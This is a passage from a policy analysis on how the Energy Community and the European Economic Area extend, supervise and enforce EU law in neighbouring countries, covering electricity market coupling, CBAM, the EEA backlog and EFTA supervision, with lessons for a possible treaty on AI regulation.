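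ACER can act only in situations "affecting at least one Contracting Party and one Member State", according to the adapted regulation as quoted in the Government of Moldova's *Tabel de concordanță*, a table that compares EU provisions with Moldovan law. If grid operators from Serbia and Hungary cannot agree on a method and their regulators refer the matter upwards, ACER can decide to the extent that Hungary is affected. If the dispute involves only Serbia and Montenegro, a board of the Contracting Parties' own regulators decides. Grid operators in the Contracting Parties must also apply the Europe-wide methods that ACER approves, according to the Energy Community's *Electricity*.

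An early case was the plan to bring the neighbours' power exchanges into the common system. All the exchanges had to submit a joint proposal, and ACER, an EU agency, expected to decide on it by July 2025. ACER was thus deciding how companies in non-member states would join a market, whereas Norway accepts such decisions only when an EFTA body formally adopts them.

The ministers could create these reciprocal duties without amending the treaty, because Title III already allowed rules that bind both sides. A new AI treaty would have to allow such rules from the start.

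### The steps from national law to access

A country first passes the laws, and its energy regulator issues the technical rules. The country then sends the Secretariat the complete set, with translations, tables that match each EU provision to a national one, and confirmation that nothing else in national law conflicts. The Secretariat has up to three months to assess the file, and the Commission has up to five more months. The Commission can confirm compliance or issue an opinion with recommendations, as the Energy Community's *Electricity Integration Package* explains.

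Grid operators and exchanges then need about 18 months for technical work. In July 2026 the ministers acknowledged that this work should start only after a positive opinion, and that a country given recommendations must first carry them out in full and pass another assessment (Energy Community Secretariat, *2026 Informal Ministerial Council*, 2026).

Serbia was the first country to go through the check. Verification began on 22 October 2025, the Secretariat finished in eight weeks, and the Commission replied on 14 May 2026, two days before its deadline. The reply, an opinion with recommendations, completed the check, but Serbia did not pass. In June the energy minister, Dubravka Đedović Handanović, told the Energy Community (2026) that Serbia had fulfilled the conditions for joining the EU's electricity market, but added that it would have to align its rules further before it could join.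 In November B92's *Jeftinija struja i sigurnije snabdevanje* (2026) carried a statement by the EU's delegation in Belgrade that Serbia had been the first to complete the formal check.

Serbia's target date for market coupling has also moved. In February 2025 its power exchange aimed for the last quarter of 2026, according to Argus' *Serbia aims to couple its electricity market in 4Q26* (2025). By October the target was the last quarter of 2027 (Balkan Green Energy News' *Serbia eyes last quarter of 2027 for power market coupling with EU* (2025)). That December the Energy Community (2025) put the earliest coupling for any Contracting Party at 2028. On 26 November 2026, the headline of Politika's *Србија би 2027. могла да се прикључи тржишту електричне енергије ЕУ* (2026) still gave 2027 as a possible date. That looks too early, because even with a positive opinion at the end of July 2026,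 18 months of technical work would have lasted until early 2028.

Ukraine shows how much work remains after the main law is passed. In April 2026 it adopted a market coupling law that provides for officially designated power exchanges. The regulator then had to create a procedure for appointing and supervising them, which CMS's *Ukraine launches NEMO appointment procedure to support EU electricity market integration* describes as one of the first detailed rules under the new law. By 22 June Ukraine had adopted laws for the four general acts and part of one technical code. It still had no laws for the other four codes, and verification had not started.

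Countries that wanted to couple their electricity markets in 2028 had to apply by the end of July 2026. They seem to have needed a positive opinion first, since Balkan Green Energy News' *Serbia first Energy Community contracting party to enter verification phase* tied Serbia's chance of meeting the deadline to getting one. On 2 July, no country had received one. Serbia still had to act on the recommendations it had received. The Commission was reviewing Montenegro's and Moldova's laws and had until October and November to finish. North Macedonia had only just entered verification. None of the four seems to have announced that it met the deadline, so a start in 2028 may depend on an exception or a later application round.

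The delay harms even a country that prepared well. Ivan Asanović, the head of Montenegro's grid operator, told Balkan Green Energy News (2026) in May that a positive opinion by June would allow coupling with Italy in early 2028. The two countries' grid operators and regulators had already prepared some of the technical steps. But Montenegro had requested the Commission's review only in March and could not control its speed.

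Serbia could also apparently pass the check while still in breach of the ministers' ruling on the Kosovo border. The check examines whether national law contains the EU's rules, but the breach is a matter of conduct, because Serbia has failed to offer capacity at the border. At the same July meeting, the ministers called for immediate compliance with the ruling but did not make it a condition for a positive opinion.

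### The carbon charge on imported electricity

Since 1 January 2026 the neighbours have had another reason to want coupling. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) charges importers for the carbon emissions of certain goods, including electricity, at a price linked to what EU power stations pay. The aim is to keep production from moving to countries where emitting is cheaper.

For electricity from coal, the charge can exceed any profit from trade. Suppose that North in the earlier example is outside the EU, that its power stations emit one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and that the carbon price is €80 a tonne. The importer would then owe €80 on each megawatt-hour and earn at most €40 from the price difference, so nobody exports. If the power stations emit 0.4 tonnes instead, the charge is €32, and trade grows until the price gap has shrunk to €32, which happens at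 200 megawatts instead of 500.

The charge also applies to electricity in transit, as Balkan Green Energy News' *Energy Community's EU integration pace steady but CBAM looms* (2024) reported before the charge took effect. EU members therefore also have an interest in a solution, because electricity often crosses the western Balkans on its way from one member to another.

Coupled markets are an awkward case for CBAM. The algorithm matches bids from many countries at once, so there is no importer who has bought a particular megawatt-hour abroad. The 2023 regulation that created the charge therefore allows an exemption for a country with a coupled market if the EU finds no technical way to apply the charge there. The country must also meet several conditions:

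- it has an agreement with the EU that obliges it to apply EU electricity law, and its national law does so;
- it has committed itself to climate neutrality by 2050 and given the Commission a timetable for its climate measures;
- it prevents electricity from countries without an exemption from entering the EU through its grid;
- it makes progress towards carbon pricing, with an emissions trading system for electricity at a price equivalent to the EU's by 1 January 2030.

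The Energy Community Treaty provides the agreement, and verification is relevant to the part about national law. Meeting the climate conditions is much more expensive for a country that burns coal. Serbia's minister said that the country's large share of coal made it hard to qualify, and that the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) had "seriously challenged" preparations for market coupling.

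It is unclear how much trade the charge has prevented. The record of the July meeting includes the ministers' concerns but no estimate of lost exports, and Serbia's minister gave no figure either. A comparison with 2025 would not be enough to tell, because hydropower exports from the Balkans can rise in a wet year and exporters can become importers in a dry one.

The evidence that CBAM affected legislation is stronger. Serbia introduced a tax on greenhouse gas emissions and another on carbon-intensive imports, and both laws took effect on the same day as the CBAM charge, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid in the country of origin, so the emissions tax lets Serbia keep some of the money that would otherwise go to the EU.

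The exemption has been badly timed as a reward for coupling, though. In December 2024 the Secretariat reported that no Contracting Party was on track to obtain it before payments began. Countries have been subject to the charge since January 2026 and cannot escape it through coupling before 2028, however quickly they reform. The Commission has proposed amendments to the charge, which the ministers generally welcomed in July as a step towards addressing some of their concerns.

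### What moved the governments

All nine Contracting Parties had a legal duty to adopt the package by the end of 2023, and a year later the Secretariat lowered all their scores for missing the deadline. Serbia and Moldova had finished by December 2025, and four parties were in verification by July 2026. The duty was the same throughout, so something else must explain why some governments started to act and others did not.

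A standard account of why governments adopt EU rules comes from a 2004 article by Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier on the countries then about to join the EU. They found that governments mostly adopted the rules when the Union offered a large and credible reward, above all membership, and when adoption was not too damaging to the government at home. These incentives explained more than either of two alternatives, that governments come to regard the rules as legitimate or that they copy them to solve their own problems.

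The neighbours' incentives differ. On 4 November 2026 the Commission presented accession roadmaps for four of them, according to The New Union Post's *All the target dates in accession roadmaps for 4 candidates* (2026). A land border with the EU roughly indicates how much a country can gain from coupling. The table compares each country's roadmap status and land border with its progress on the package.

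| Contracting Party | Land border with the EU | Accession roadmap | Laws and rules, 22 June 2026 | Verification, early July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia | Yes | No | Complete, according to Serbia | Opinion with recommendations |
| Moldova | Yes | Yes | Complete, according to Moldova | With the Commission |
| Montenegro | Yes | Yes | Complete, according to Montenegro | With the Commission |
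| North Macedonia | Yes | No | All nine adopted | Just started |
| Albania | Yes | Yes | All nine adopted | Not started |
| Ukraine | Yes | Yes | Four adopted, one in part | Not started |
| Kosovo | No | No | Three in parliament, the rest in drafting or pending | Not started |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Yes | No | Four in parliament, five pending | Not started |
| Georgia | No | No | One adopted, two in drafting, six not applicable | Not started |

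The prospect of membership explains less than one might expect. Serbia finished first, though it was not among the four candidates nearest to joining, and North Macedonia reached verification even though a dispute with Bulgaria has held up its accession talks for years. Albania and Ukraine, which have roadmaps, were behind both. The roadmaps came after most of these reforms, so they could not have caused the earlier ones, but they show which countries the Commission considered close to joining.

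Market access fits the adoption record somewhat better. All five countries that had adopted the whole package share a land border with the EU, while Kosovo and Georgia do not and are far behind. Georgia comes closest to having treaty duties without a reward. It has no neighbouring EU market to couple with, and in 2024 its government put off accession talks until the end of 2028. Only three of the nine acts apply to Georgia, and it had adopted one of them. But because Georgia lacks both incentives, its case cannot be used to tell whether market access or accession matters more.

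Bosnia is the main exception. It borders Croatia and exports electricity, much of it from coal, so it would gain a lot from coupling and from an exemption. Yet its laws were still in parliament in June. The need for agreement between its two entities is the kind of domestic obstacle that Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had in mind. A larger reward might not affect the politicians who can block a law, just as the penalties didn't.

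EU money could also explain compliance. The EU has promised the western Balkans €6 billion in grants and loans for 2024 to 2027 in return for reforms, and Ukraine receives aid on similar terms. Energy market reform is among the conditions. But according to the *First Independent Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Reform Agenda* (2026) by CEP, a Belgrade think tank, Serbia had failed to achieve 28 of the reform steps it had promised in exchange for this money. The same government still adopted the whole electricity package in that period. Either the prospect of market access made the difference or electricity law was easier to pass than the missing reforms. The threat of losing the money was also weak, because each missed step brought a grace period of 12 or 24 months.

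Moldova wants coupling largely for cheaper and safer imports, a motive that none of these incentives covers. It can export only 135 megawatts, so CBAM's carbon charge costs it little. Its energy minister, Dorin Junghietu, said the energy crisis had sped up reforms that might otherwise have taken many more years. The charge should also matter little to Albania, which gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower, yet Albania adopted all nine acts too. CBAM therefore cannot explain reform across the region, although it probably explains Serbia's carbon taxes.

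The treaty's own pressure seems to have mattered less than EU money and the prospect of membership. After the ministers ruled against Kosovo and Ukraine in December 2025, Ukraine, which was receiving far more EU money and was closer to membership, passed its coupling law within four months. Kosovo's bills were still in parliament in June 2026. But Kosovo had also spent most of 2025 in political deadlock after an election, so incentives may not fully explain the difference.

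Nine countries are too few to separate causes that the EU deliberately combines. According to the Energy Community, Yolanda Garcia Mezquita, a Commission energy official, told the July meeting that market integration was "closely linked" to enlargement. Most plausibly, incentives determined whether and when governments acted, and the treaty determined what they enacted and who checked it. Without the treaty, governments would have had no adapted text to adopt and no agreement of the kind that the CBAM exemption requires. But the record up to the end of 2024 suggests that the treaty alone would have led to very little action.

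The EU keeps adding smaller rewards of this kind. On 30 November 2026 the ministers adopted a framework under which the EU and the Contracting Parties will recognise each other's renewable electricity certificates, according to RTRS's *Кошарац*. In July they had asked for it to include safeguards against countries that do not comply with the relevant EU law.

The EU could make market coupling conditional on compliance because none of the nine countries already had it. The AI market is already open, so the EU would first have to find something to withhold. It could follow the example of CBAM, which put a new cost on existing trade and offered relief to neighbours that adopt EU rules. For instance, the EU could require extra checks on models from countries without adequate supervision and waive those checks for members of an AI treaty community. Neighbours would then probably complain, as Serbia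 does about electricity, that the cost begins immediately and the relief takes years.

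## The European Economic Area: how rules are taken over, supervised and enforced

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein already have the market access that Serbia and Moldova are working towards. The EEA Agreement, which took effect in 1994 (1995 for Liechtenstein), opened the EU's single market in goods, services, capital and labour to them. It does not cover the EU's customs union or its farm and fisheries policies. In return for access, the three countries take over the EU's market law and contribute €3.268 billion to 15 EU members for 2021 to 2028. Since they already have access, the EU cannot offer it again as an incentive to adopt each new law, and an AI treaty would have the same difficulty.

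### An EU regulation on its way to Norway

In May 2025 the EU adopted Regulation 2025/914, which revised its rules on financial benchmarks, the reference rates that banks use in loans and other contracts. EU members have applied it since 1 January 2026.

The process of extending an EU act to Norway can begin before the EU adopts it. Under Article 99 of the EEA Agreement, the Commission must seek advice from experts in the EEA EFTA states when it drafts a law, as it does from experts in EU countries. The three governments can also send joint comments, but they have no vote in the European Parliament or the Council.

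Norwegian ministries meanwhile judge whether the act is relevant to the EEA. The label "Text with EEA relevance" reflects only the EU's opinion, and the EFTA states can disagree. Judging relevance has become harder because the EU now passes more cross-sector packages that combine market rules with climate, security or technology policy. This makes it less clear where the agreement's scope ends (Meinich 2025, *Hvordan bør statsforvaltningen jobbe med å følge opp Eldring-utredningens anbefalinger*, slides on following up an official review of the agreement).

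If the three EEA EFTA states consider the act relevant, their experts draft a decision with the EFTA Secretariat. They may ask for an adaptation text, which changes how the act applies to the three states, for example by naming a different authority. The EEA Joint Committee, in which diplomats from the three states meet the EU, then adopts the decision. It usually meets eight times a year, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* (2026). Under Article 93 the three states must speak with one voice, so any one of them can hold up an act for all three.

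By July 2026, the Norwegian government had listed the benchmark regulation as ready for the Joint Committee, subject to approval by the Norwegian parliament, the Storting, because Norway has to amend a statute (Regjeringen, 2026). Article 103 of the EEA Agreement allows for such approval. If approval takes more than six months, the state should apply the decision provisionally, unless it notifies the others that it cannot. The Storting can also consent in advance, as it did for a 2023 regulation on public datasets.

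The last step is to incorporate the act into national law. EU regulations have no direct effect in Norway. Article 7 requires Norway to make a regulation part of its law "as such", which it usually does through a short provision that refers to the full text. For a directive, Norway can choose the form and method of implementation.

Some acts go through this process quickly. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, applied from 25 May 2018, and the Joint Committee took it over on 6 July. Companies wanted data to keep flowing across the border. The Data Governance Act, which regulates the sharing and reuse of data, applied in the EU from September 2023, but the Joint Committee did not take it over until December 2025. As in the Energy Community, the speed seems to depend mostly on how much the parties want a law, since the GDPR was taken over quickly despite being complex.

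### When a state refuses

Under Article 102, the Joint Committee must decide on an act as close as possible to its adoption by the EU, so that the law can apply throughout the EEA at the same time. If the parties cannot agree, they have six months from the matter's referral to the Committee, or until the act enters into force in the EU if that is later, to find an alternative, such as recognising existing national law as equivalent. If they find none, the affected part of the agreement is suspended after another six months, unless the Committee decides otherwise. Rights that people and companies have already acquired remain valid.

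A country that refuses can therefore lose part of its market access in about a year, without any vote to impose the penalty. In theory this is much stronger than the Energy Community's sanctions, which one friendly government can block, but nobody has ever let the suspension take effect.

The one serious test was the EU's third Postal Directive of 2008, which ended the remaining national monopolies on delivering light letters. Norwegian trade unions and rural politicians feared worse service outside the cities and worse conditions for postal workers. The governing Labour Party's congress voted against the directive in April 2011. The next month the foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the EU that Norway would not take over the directive.

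The EU protested and discussed countermeasures. In January 2013, The Nordic Page's *EU Threatens Norway with Sanctions* (2013) reported that the EU had threatened, for the first time since 1994, to punish Norway for neglecting its commitments. That autumn Norway elected a centre-right government, which had no objection to the directive and withdrew the refusal. The directive entered Norwegian law in 2016, six years late according to Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur de Bruxelles pour leur retard*.

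The election is enough to explain the outcome, since the new governing parties already favoured the directive. It is unknown whether suspension would have made Labour give in. Suspension would have removed postal rules from the agreement, which might have inconvenienced the Norwegian postal company abroad but would hardly have hurt the voters who opposed the directive.

The threat of suspension would be weaker still in a new field, because suspension applies to the part of the agreement that the new law directly affects. If the EEA had no AI rules and a state refused the first ones, there might be little related law to suspend, except perhaps the law on products that contain AI.

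The EU is less hesitant when its own producers want protection. In November 2025 it restricted imports of ferro-alloys, metals used in steelmaking, without exempting Norway and Iceland. It relied on Article 112, which permits safeguards against serious economic difficulties. At the EEA Council, the twice-yearly meeting of ministers, Iceland's foreign minister, Þorgerður Katrín Gunnarsdóttir, said the Commission had never before used the article to suspend EEA rights (EEA Council, 2026). The Commission replied that the EFTA states belong to the single market but not to the EU's trade policy. Neighbours considering an AI treaty would see that even the deepest form of market access has exceptions.

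### The backlog

States rarely need to refuse an act openly, because they can delay adopting it. On 8 April 2026, the backlog of acts that already applied in the EU but were not yet in the EEA Agreement stood at 595, according to the EEA Council's *Progress Report by the EEA Joint Committee* (2026). The table compares that count with the two before it and separates acts whose EU deadline had passed less than six months earlier.

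| Date | Acts waiting | Less than six months late | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | 610 | 246 | 364 |
| 1 October 2025 | 615 | 195 | 420 |
| 8 April 2026 | 595 | 214 | 381 |

The total hardly moved over the year, but the older part rose by 56 acts and then fell by 39. The total can also change quickly. The Norwegian government put it at 556 after the Joint Committee's meeting on 5 June 2026. Energi og Klima's *EUs tydelige beskjed* quotes Nicolas von Lingen, the Commission's head of EEA affairs, as saying it had reached a record 677 by September.

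The Joint Committee now seems to process an average act faster than it did in 2014, despite the record backlog. Euractiv reports a backlog of 506 acts in 2014, when the EFTA states received roughly 300 to 400 new acts a year. In 2025 they received 807. If a queue is fairly stable, its length divided by the number of items leaving it each year gives the average wait, which for 2014 comes to between 15 and 20 months. The committee incorporated 388 acts in the six months to 18 May 2026, or nearly 800 a year, so the April backlog represents a wait of about nine months. These estimates are crude, since some acts leave the list because the EU repeals them.

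Averages are a poor guide to the handling of an important law, however, because many of the acts concern routine matters, such as limits on contaminants in food, which officials can handle in batches. Difficult acts remain unresolved for many years. The May 2026 report lists a 2003 regulation on genetically modified food among the unresolved files. The oldest energy act on the list is a 2011 regulation against manipulation of wholesale energy markets.

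The two sides disagree about whether a backlog is acceptable in principle. The Norwegian foreign ministry says there will always be one because Norway is not an EU member. Von Lingen told a seminar in September that the agreement contains no inherent delay and that the Commission regards the backlog as a legal matter. The text of Article 102 supports him, since its stated purpose is simultaneous application. The Joint Committee can hardly finish on the day the EU adopts an act, which excuses a delay of months but not one of fifteen years.

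#### Electricity laws that Albania has accepted and Norway has not

Four of the unresolved acts belong to the Electricity Integration Package: the Electricity Directive and Electricity Regulation of 2019, the regulation on ACER, and the code on restoring the grid after a blackout. Albania and North Macedonia have adopted the package in full. Norway's government has announced that the electricity market rules and the ACER regulation will wait until the end of the 2025–2029 parliamentary term, according to Energi og Klima's *EU-politiker Villy Søvndal om Norges EØS-etterslep*. Even if the next parliament approved them immediately, they would be ten years old by then.

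Norway's power market is nevertheless far more integrated with the EU's than Albania's is. It already operates under earlier EU energy laws, and its prices are calculated together with those of its neighbours. That may be why Norway can wait, whereas Albania needs the package to enter the common market. Many Norwegians blame that market for high prices at home, and Støre, now prime minister, has justified the delay by pointing to expensive and unstable electricity in Europe.

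Voting rules matter too, since a majority can bind a reluctant country in the Energy Community but not in the EEA.

Norway does sometimes accept EU laws it has held up. In January 2025 the Centre Party, which opposes closer energy ties with the EU, left the government in a dispute over three other energy laws, on renewables, energy efficiency and buildings. Its departure removed the obstacle to all three, and the Joint Committee took them over in July. As with the Postal Directive, Norwegian politics decided the matter, and Article 102 played no visible part.

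The Commission has lately looked for other ways to apply pressure. Norway has been negotiating since summer 2025 to join the EU's health union, which coordinates the response to health crises. Speaking to members of the European Parliament in October 2026, von Lingen asked whether the EU could use the EEA model for the health union or needed one that worked better. Energi og Klima interprets this as a warning that a separate Norwegian decision-making track may be unacceptable while the backlog is so large. The EU may get further by withholding new cooperation than by threatening to suspend existing cooperation, as it found with electricity market coupling.

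David McAllister, who chairs the European Parliament's foreign affairs committee, fears that the UK and Switzerland could follow Norway's example of deliberate delay. For an AI treaty community, this may be the most relevant objection to the EEA's procedure, because a government that is obliged to keep up with EU rules can still fall behind for a decade without formally refusing anything.

### The EFTA Surveillance Authority and the EFTA Court

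Once an act is in the agreement, supervision is much stricter. The EEA has a two-pillar system, in which EU bodies oversee EU members and separate EFTA bodies oversee Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A college of three, one from each state, leads the EFTA Surveillance Authority, and its members may not take instructions from any government. The Authority can start cases on its own initiative or after a complaint, and has some powers over companies.

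Much of the EFTA Surveillance Authority's work is informal. For example, it commented on a set of draft Norwegian regulations, Norway then changed them, and officials continued to talk while Norway wrote the accompanying guidelines (EFTA Surveillance Authority, 2025). A government can thus fix draft rules that would cause a breach before adopting them, without a formal case.

If talks fail, the EFTA Surveillance Authority sends a letter of formal notice and then a reasoned opinion with a deadline, much as the Energy Community's Secretariat does. If the state still does not comply, the Authority can sue it in the EFTA Court in Luxembourg, where three judges decide the case.

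The EFTA Court's judgments bind the state, but the court cannot impose fines because the EFTA states did not give it that power, which the Court of Justice has. In 2007 the EFTA Court found that Norway's pension rules discriminated against widowers. Norway did not fully carry out the judgment, so the EFTA Surveillance Authority sued again, and in 2011 the court could only declare that Norway had breached its duty to comply.

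Private claims partly make up for this. In *Sveinbjörnsdóttir* (1998), a case about an Icelandic worker whose employer had gone bankrupt, the EFTA Court held that a state must compensate people who suffer loss because it has failed to apply EEA law properly. The principle is useful when a breach harms identifiable people, but it would rarely help if a government failed to inspect an AI developer and nothing had gone wrong yet.

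National courts can also ask the EFTA Court how to interpret EEA law. Its answers are advisory, and even supreme courts have no express duty to ask. In the EU, the highest courts must normally refer such questions to the Court of Justice, and its answers bind them. Norwegian and Icelandic judges usually follow the EFTA Court's opinions, so the difference is smaller in practice than in law, but how much smaller depends on how willing they are to ask. The EFTA Court takes account of the Court of Justice's rulings to keep the law uniform.

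None of these procedures applies to the main backlog, because an act that is not in the agreement binds nobody in the three states. A second, smaller backlog consists of Joint Committee decisions awaiting parliamentary approval. In April 2026, 26 decisions had been waiting for more than six months, up from 19 the previous October. Stortinget's *Informasjonspakke fra faggruppe på EØS/EU* (2026), a briefing paper for Norwegian members of parliament, notes that the Commission's representative was particularly critical of these delays at a meeting in May.

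### How Norway misapplied welfare law for years

The worst known failure to apply EEA law in Norway involved rules that were already fully part of Norwegian law. An EU regulation on social security lets people keep certain cash benefits when they stay in another EEA country. Norway incorporated the current version of the regulation in June 2012. But the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration (NAV) kept applying an older statutory requirement that recipients of sickness benefit, work assessment allowance and some care benefits stay in Norway. It demanded money back from people who had travelled without permission, and reported some of them for fraud.

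On 28 October 2019 the government admitted the mistake. It first estimated that at least 48 people had been wrongly convicted, 36 of them sentenced to prison, and that about 2,400 had faced wrongful repayment claims. Norway then appointed an inquiry led by law professor Finn Arnesen. Its 2020 report, *Blindsonen* ("The Blind Spot"), found that the ministry, NAV, prosecutors, defence lawyers, judges and legal scholars had all overlooked the rules. Some of the practice had conflicted with older EEA rules even before 2012.

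The EFTA Surveillance Authority had not uncovered the error either. Checking whether a state has incorporated an act is fairly easy, and Norway would have passed because its law contained the complete regulation. The error was in how thousands of officials routinely applied the rules, which conflicted with that text. An implementation score like the Energy Community's would probably have missed it too.

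Benefit recipients exposed it through appeals. From 2017, the National Insurance Court, which hears such appeals, ruled against NAV in several cases. NAV accepted the individual results but kept its general practice until 2019, and officials did not recognise what it meant for people already convicted until then.

Norway's Supreme Court later asked the EFTA Court about a man, identified as N, who had been sentenced to prison after drawing work assessment allowance during stays in Italy. In May 2021 the EFTA Court advised that Norway could not make the benefit conditional on staying in the country in such a case, and in July the Supreme Court acquitted N.

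An AI treaty could not rely on errors being discovered in the same way. NAV's error harmed thousands of people, each with a reason to appeal, and still went undiscovered for years. If a national AI regulator read the rules too leniently, the developer would benefit and the people at risk would probably not know. The supervisory body would have to examine how the regulator handles actual models, which would require access to evaluations and incident files.

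### What the EU's Court of Justice permits

The EEA's negotiators originally planned a joint court rather than a separate one. Their 1991 draft provided for an EEA Court on which judges from the Court of Justice would sit with judges from the EFTA states. The Commission asked the Court of Justice whether this was compatible with the treaties of the Community, the EU's predecessor.

In Opinion 1/91 the Court of Justice rejected the draft agreement's plan for a joint court. Even EEA rules that copied Community rules word for word could acquire different meanings, because they served a trade agreement rather than a process of integration. But the joint court's interpretation of them would influence Community law. The joint court would also sometimes have to decide whether the Community or its members were responsible for a matter, which only the Court of Justice may do. Finally, the draft let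 courts in EFTA states ask the Court of Justice questions without being bound by the answers, and the Court refused to give answers that were only advisory.

The negotiators dropped the joint court and created the EFTA Court, which had jurisdiction only over the EFTA states. The Joint Committee was to deal with conflicts between the two courts' case law. In Opinion 1/92, the Court of Justice accepted this, on condition that the Committee's decisions could not affect the Court of Justice's own case law. If the EU and the EFTA states disagree about a rule taken from EU law, they can jointly ask the Court of Justice to interpret it. Arbitrators may rule on the scope or duration of safeguards, but not on the meaning of such a rule.

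Ten years later, in Opinion 1/00, the Court of Justice approved a planned aviation treaty with countries in central and eastern Europe as well as Norway and Iceland. It stated two conditions. The agreement must leave the essential powers of the Community and its institutions unchanged, and its procedures must not bind those institutions to a particular interpretation of Community rules. Under this treaty, courts outside the Community could also send questions to the Court of Justice, but the answers would bind them.

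Under these opinions, an AI treaty could have a court for the neighbours alone, as the EEA does, or use the Court of Justice itself, provided that court's rulings are binding. It could not have a joint tribunal whose reading of the AI Act would bind the Commission. The treaty therefore cannot give a neighbour equal influence over the meaning of shared rules.

### Rules without a vote

This adds to a more basic complaint about the EEA, that Norwegians, Icelanders and Liechtensteiners live under laws their representatives never voted on. Norway has examined the problem in two official reviews. The first, *Utenfor og innenfor* ("Outside and Inside"), was led by the law professor Fredrik Sejersted and published in 2012. It called the lack of a vote the most problematic part of Norway's relationship with the EU. It also found that the arrangement dampened political debate in Norway and made it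 harder to hold the government to account for its European policy.

The committee replied that this was a known drawback of taking part in European integration without joining the EU. Most of its members thought the agreement had served Norway's interests well. The second review, led by the trade union economist Line Eldring, reported in 2024 and compared the EEA with the looser arrangements of Switzerland, the UK and Canada. It concluded that none of them would suit Norway as well as the EEA, and recommended earlier involvement in EU lawmaking, more public debate and faster work on the backlog.

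It is reasonable to expect a country to accept rules it had no vote on in return for market access, as long as the country can refuse. Norway legally can, because the Joint Committee needs its agreement, and it can also leave the EEA with twelve months' notice. But refusing one directive puts other benefits at risk, and leaving puts all of them at risk. Norway has openly refused only once in more than thirty years, which suggests that its veto is worth much less than a vote.

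The other reply is that the EFTA states have influence before a law is adopted. They take part in 19 EU agencies, and in the six months to May 2026 they commented on five matters, including the EU's space law and its proposal on critical medicines. This influence is real in technical fields where Norway has expertise, such as energy and shipping, but it weakens once EU ministers and members of parliament start bargaining with one another.

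The objection has also grown stronger since 2012. According to Meinich, the number of detailed acts that the Commission adopts under powers in existing laws has risen sharply, and about 90% of new acts are regulations, which Norway must copy exactly. EU bodies are gaining more enforcement powers. The AI Act reflects all these changes, since the Commission can adjust the Act's computing threshold and enforces the rules on frontier models itself.

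In August 2026, *Har vært et supperåd* (Skårderud and Jølle, 2026) reported that a broad majority of Norwegian politicians wanted the Storting involved earlier in EU and EEA matters. Supporters ranged from the Conservatives to Bjørnar Moxnes of the far-left Red Party, who called the existing parliamentary committee a "supperåd", roughly a powerless talking shop. A working group's proposal, published by the Storting, would have the government tell this committee what stage each important act has reached, so that its members could comment before incorporation.

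There is less agreement on how much consent to require. In November the Storting rejected a proposal to set a higher bar for passing EU laws. Vermes (2026) complained in *De banker gjennom EUs lover* that even the Progress Party, which is critical of the EEA, voted against it. Funderud (2026) reports in *Ut mot regjeringen* that when the government announced changes to its EEA work in September, the Centre Party's leader, Trygve Slagsvold Vedum, warned that they could cost households dearly.

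In late August 2026 Icelanders voted against continuing talks on EU membership, and the prime minister, Kristrún Frostadóttir, concluded that most of the country was satisfied with the present situation. That reads too much into the result, because someone can oppose EU membership and also dislike the EEA. Still, Icelanders turned down a route towards voting rights in the EU, which weakens the claim that the EEA forces its terms on unwilling countries. But the result does not give the Norwegian or Icelandic parliament any more say over the next regulation.

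## How EU agencies' decisions bind firms in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

Some EU laws let an EU body give orders to individual companies. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein found these laws harder to accept than ordinary regulations, even though they had no vote on either. The problem became serious after the 2008 financial crisis, when the EU created three agencies to supervise banks, insurers and securities markets. National supervisors still do most of the supervision, but the agencies can instruct them and, in some cases, send binding decisions directly to firms. One of the agencies, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), also directly supervises credit rating agencies, the companies that assess how likely borrowers are to repay.

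If ESMA had sent such an order to a company in Oslo, it would have exercised state power in a country that is not an EU member. The Norwegian constitution lets parliament transfer such power only to an international organisation that Norway belongs to or is joining. Staying outside the system was also unattractive, because Norwegian banks and funds sell their services across the single market, where the new supervisors oversaw their competitors. The EEA Council acknowledged both "constitutional challenges for some of the EEA EFTA States" and the need to keep the market's rules uniform.

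### The 2014 agreement on financial supervision

In October 2014, finance ministers from the EU and the EEA EFTA states agreed on a way round the problem. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the EU and EEA-EFTA Ministers of Finance and Economy* (2014), the EU agency writes a draft, and the EFTA Surveillance Authority then adopts the binding decision and addresses it to the firm or the national supervisor. A firm that objects can go to the EFTA Court. If the agency and the Authority disagree, either can refer the matter to the EEA Joint Committee, and the ministers promised a procedure for calling urgent meetings.

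Only binding decisions take this route. The agencies can send recommendations directly to supervisors and firms in the three countries, just as they do inside the EU. According to *ESA som tilsynsmyndigheit av finansielle teneste i den indre marknad*, a Norwegian law article on the arrangement, much of the EU's guidance on financial services takes this non-binding form. Supervisors from the three countries also sit on the agencies' boards but cannot vote.

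The Joint Committee added the agencies to the EEA Agreement on 30 September 2016, almost six years after the EU created them. In the meantime, a backlog of other financial laws built up.

The ministers justified the arrangement by the exceptional need for financial stability, but it has since become a template. When the European Commission proposed adding the EU's law on crypto-assets to the EEA Agreement, it wrote that the draft "replicates in essence the financial services approach". The law is now part of the Agreement.

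The agencies' powers have also grown. In 2019 the EU made ESMA the supervisor of certain firms that report trading data and of the administrators of some financial benchmarks. The Joint Committee adopted the same change in spring 2026, and Norway agreed subject to the Storting's consent. Europalov's *Revisjon av EUs finanstilsyn* puts Norway's yearly contribution to the agencies at an estimated 16.5 million kroner.

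The draft text in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/735* (2026) lets the EFTA Surveillance Authority demand information from data-reporting firms in the three countries, inspect their premises and fine them. The Authority must pass the information it collects to ESMA, whose officials may take part in the Authority's investigations. If an inspection needs a national judge's approval, the judge may check that the order is authentic and proportionate but may not review whether the investigation is necessary. Only the EFTA Court can rule on whether the Authority's decision is lawful, and the firm must obey the decision in the meantime unless that court suspends it.

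For AI, the clause on ESMA's officials is probably the most useful part of the model. It lets EU experts join investigations of a neighbour's company, under the authority of a body the neighbour helped to set up.

### One decision from start to finish

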